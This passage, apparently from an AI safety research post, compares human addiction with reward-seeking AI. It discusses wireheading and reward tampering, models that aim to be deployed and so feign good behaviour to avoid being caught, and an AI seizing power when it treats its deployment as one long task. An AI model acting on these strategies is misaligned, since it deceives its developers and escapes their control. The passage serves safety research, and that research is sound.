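Unlike an addicted person, an agent like this would have no reason to want help, because it would have no drives that compete with reward. Flanagan's other values brought him back to his resolution each morning, and people can use such moments to enter treatment or hand over a bank card. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, call the patient's own motivation absolutely essential to recovery. The agent also wouldn't be acting against its values, because it would value nothing besides reward, so it would be a poor example of reward overriding what an agent cares about.

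Pretraining gives language models many other tendencies, so they are unlikely to be as single-minded as Byrnes's agent. Another commenter doubts that even that agent would end up caring only about the button. To predict presses, it would have to learn to value many other things, and on reflection it might endorse some of them for their own sake, as people who take a job for the money sometimes come to love the work. It would then have other values that compete with the button, though not necessarily ones that people would like.

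### Learning from every dose

Each dose of a drug can change the brain of the person who takes it. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a high score during use doesn't change them. Such a model can't become more reward-seeking through use in the way that a drinker becomes addicted through drinking. Developers can also restore a copy saved before the problem began, an option that doesn't exist for people with addiction.

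But fixed weights also preserve whatever training has already produced until someone retrains the model. A person, by contrast, can slowly lose the habit of drinking by living without alcohol.

Agents that keep learning would be closer to the human case. Byrnes thinks such an agent might at first generalize too broadly and want other red buttons pressed too. It would press them, get no reward and lose interest, until it wanted only the real button pressed. A model with fixed weights might pursue the wrong buttons indefinitely.

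Byrnes expects the learning to take only a few presses. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, needed millions of rewards to become very good, but a person needs only one delicious meal to start planning a return to the restaurant. That comparison assumes an agent that can plan as people do.

Some systems fall in between. Alex Mallen warns in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that a model's goals could shift during deployment and spread between copies through stored memories or shared text, even if the weights don't change. Developers might also keep training a model while it works for customers, which would make each rewarded task more like another dose of a drug.

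### Does seeking reward weaken an AI?

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe "Dave", a composite of several patients, who started using heroin and other drugs at 14. His family repeatedly took him back in, and each time he left within days with their money and valuables. Doctors learn to watch what such patients do instead of trusting what they say. Most doctors can keep up with these patients, partly because long drug use tends to dull a patient's thinking. This decline limits the harm an addicted person can do, and by default nothing similar limits an AI.

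Addiction usually makes people less able to get what they want, because drugs damage their health and use up their money and time. There are exceptions, such as Flanagan, who kept teaching while he was drinking heavily.

Some evidence suggests that an AI could avoid such costs. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents with an adjustable "addiction" setting. Turning it up raised the share of time they spent at a simulated drug from zero to between 63% and 78%, while they moved forward about as often as before. Moving forward is a very basic ability, though. The Center for AI Safety reports that its euphoric inputs did not harm models' capabilities, but those inputs don't work like drugs.

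A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that, with a well-designed reward function, getting reward makes an AI more capable. This is plausible if the AI earns its reward by doing tasks well, but less so if it tampers with the reward. When Llama graded its own summaries, their quality collapsed, and most of Metoyer's agents with a reset action never learned their task. An AI that discovers wireheading early in training may never become capable enough to be dangerous, but one that first becomes capable by satisfying good graders could start tampering later without losing those capabilities.

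Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest an artificial brake that reduces an AI's computing power as it accumulates reward. That might restrain an AI that had taken control of its reward signal, but it would also penalize one for doing its job well.

### No known split between "wanting" and "liking"

In the best-supported theory of addiction, desire for a reward grows out of proportion to the pleasure it gives. Nobody has established that language models have separate systems for desire and pleasure that could diverge in this way.

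The Center for AI Safety compared several measures of what models like, including their choices, their self-reports and the tone of their replies. These measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers optimized "euphoric" inputs only so that models would choose them, yet the inputs also improved the models' self-reports and tone. In rats, changing dopamine altered the pursuit of rewards without altering "liking". The agreement in models is weak evidence against a similar split, because a model could also give consistent answers by playing a consistent character.

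Berg and Kaiser came closer to a self-stimulation experiment. A model wrote descriptions of two meaningless "zones", such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it reprocess this text while they added the pleasant or unpleasant pattern to its internal activity for one zone. They switched the pattern off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. In five of seven models, the pleasant pattern made a zone more attractive and the unpleasant one less attractive, although the visible text was identical.

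Researchers also gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or remove a pattern in itself. It removed the unpleasant pattern on about 35% of turns at full strength and 21% at half strength, compared with about 7% for random patterns. But it applied the pleasant pattern at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, which was not significantly more than the 10% rate at which it used the tool without earlier exposure to any pattern (p = 0.35). The model seemed to escape a bad state without seeking a good one, unlike Olds and Milner's rats, which worked hard for stimulation.

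One model had eight chances to use the tools, and the patterns did not retrain it, so the experiment couldn't reveal a craving that grows with use. It is also unclear whether the model was responding to a state of its own. Adding the pattern to text describing visits by someone called Maya moved the model's choice about as much as adding it to the model's own visits, so the pattern may have marked the zone as good or bad for anyone.

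If language models have no separate "wanting" system, they can't undergo incentive sensitization, the best-supported cause of addiction. They could still develop the runaway value estimate Redish describes, which requires only a learner whose prediction error never falls to zero, or a habit, which requires only repetition. A model could also pursue reward without any fault in its learning, and developers would then find no mismatch between what it pursued and what it reported liking.

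### Caring about something close to reward

Someone addicted to heroin wants heroin, but a model in training could come to want any of several things that nearly always occur together. When it gets a high score, training makes its recent actions more likely, and developers keep and release the version that does best. Mallen argues that if a model might come to care about the score, it might just as well care about having its actions reinforced or about being deployed, and calls all such models fitness-seekers. Each of these goals is simple and applies to every task, and none requires the extra reasoning of a model that behaves well only to serve some distant plan.

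A model that aims for the reward on a task will often behave the same way as one that aims to have each of its actions reinforced. Training reinforces an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually discounted so that later ones count for less. If a task has ten steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting, every step has a return of 1. Both models would then try to finish the task well.

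A model that wants to be deployed behaves differently from one that wants reward when reward and selection conflict. Developers could offer a model real control over its own reward inside a sealed computer system. A reward-seeking model would accept if it believed the offer, even if that meant developers would never release it. A model that wanted to be deployed would decline and appear well behaved. Mallen therefore worries that training against visible reward-seeking could produce models that are harder to catch and more likely to seize power once they can.

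Addiction has no close parallel to an AI that pursues reward mainly to survive selection. A craving persists because of how the brain learns, and a drinker doesn't usually choose each drink in order to stay a drinker. People whose identity depends on using drugs come closer. Anyone who relies on the comparison may look for an AI fixated on its reward and miss one that is trying to survive selection.

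The comparison works better for how settings activate goals. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might think about graders on tasks that resemble its training but try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. Similarly, a drinker can feel a craving in a bar but not in an office. Testing a model only in conversation could therefore miss a goal that becomes active on tasks that resemble its training.

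### What each side of the shard theory debate can infer

Optimists about shard theory can infer that reward need not become a learner's goal, and that values formed early can keep a learner away from a reward that would change those values. Most people who try drugs don't become addicted, which also supports their case. But they can't apply that rate to AI, because people usually choose whether to take a drug, while developers decide which of a model's actions to reward. The o3 checkpoints became more reward-seeking during training even though pretraining had given them many other tendencies.

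The optimists would advise rewarding the task and hiding the grader from the AI. Byrnes considers a version where an AI sends an email, a person pauses the AI and scores the email, and the AI receives the reward when it resumes. Sending a good email should then feel satisfying in itself, like eating when hungry. Byrnes still expects this to fail because a person can score only what they notice. The AI may learn to value seeming to do the task, and to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid misbehaving.

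Pessimists about AI can infer from addiction that a learner with many values can still develop one that repeatedly overrides the others. They can add that an AI might lack the competing drives and declining abilities that restrain addicted people. But they can't infer that an AI will want reward itself, since most addicted people apparently don't. An AI could still be dangerous without wanting reward, for instance if it cared above all about a particular button.

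An AI that wants reward is not necessarily the worst outcome. One commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggests that making AIs seek reward could be safer for a while, because an AI that wants a high score on its current task has less reason to scheme for the distant future. That depends on how long the AI thinks the task lasts. Mallen points out that an AI is unlikely to seize power within a short task, but if it treats its entire deployment as one task, taking over could become its best way to get a high score.
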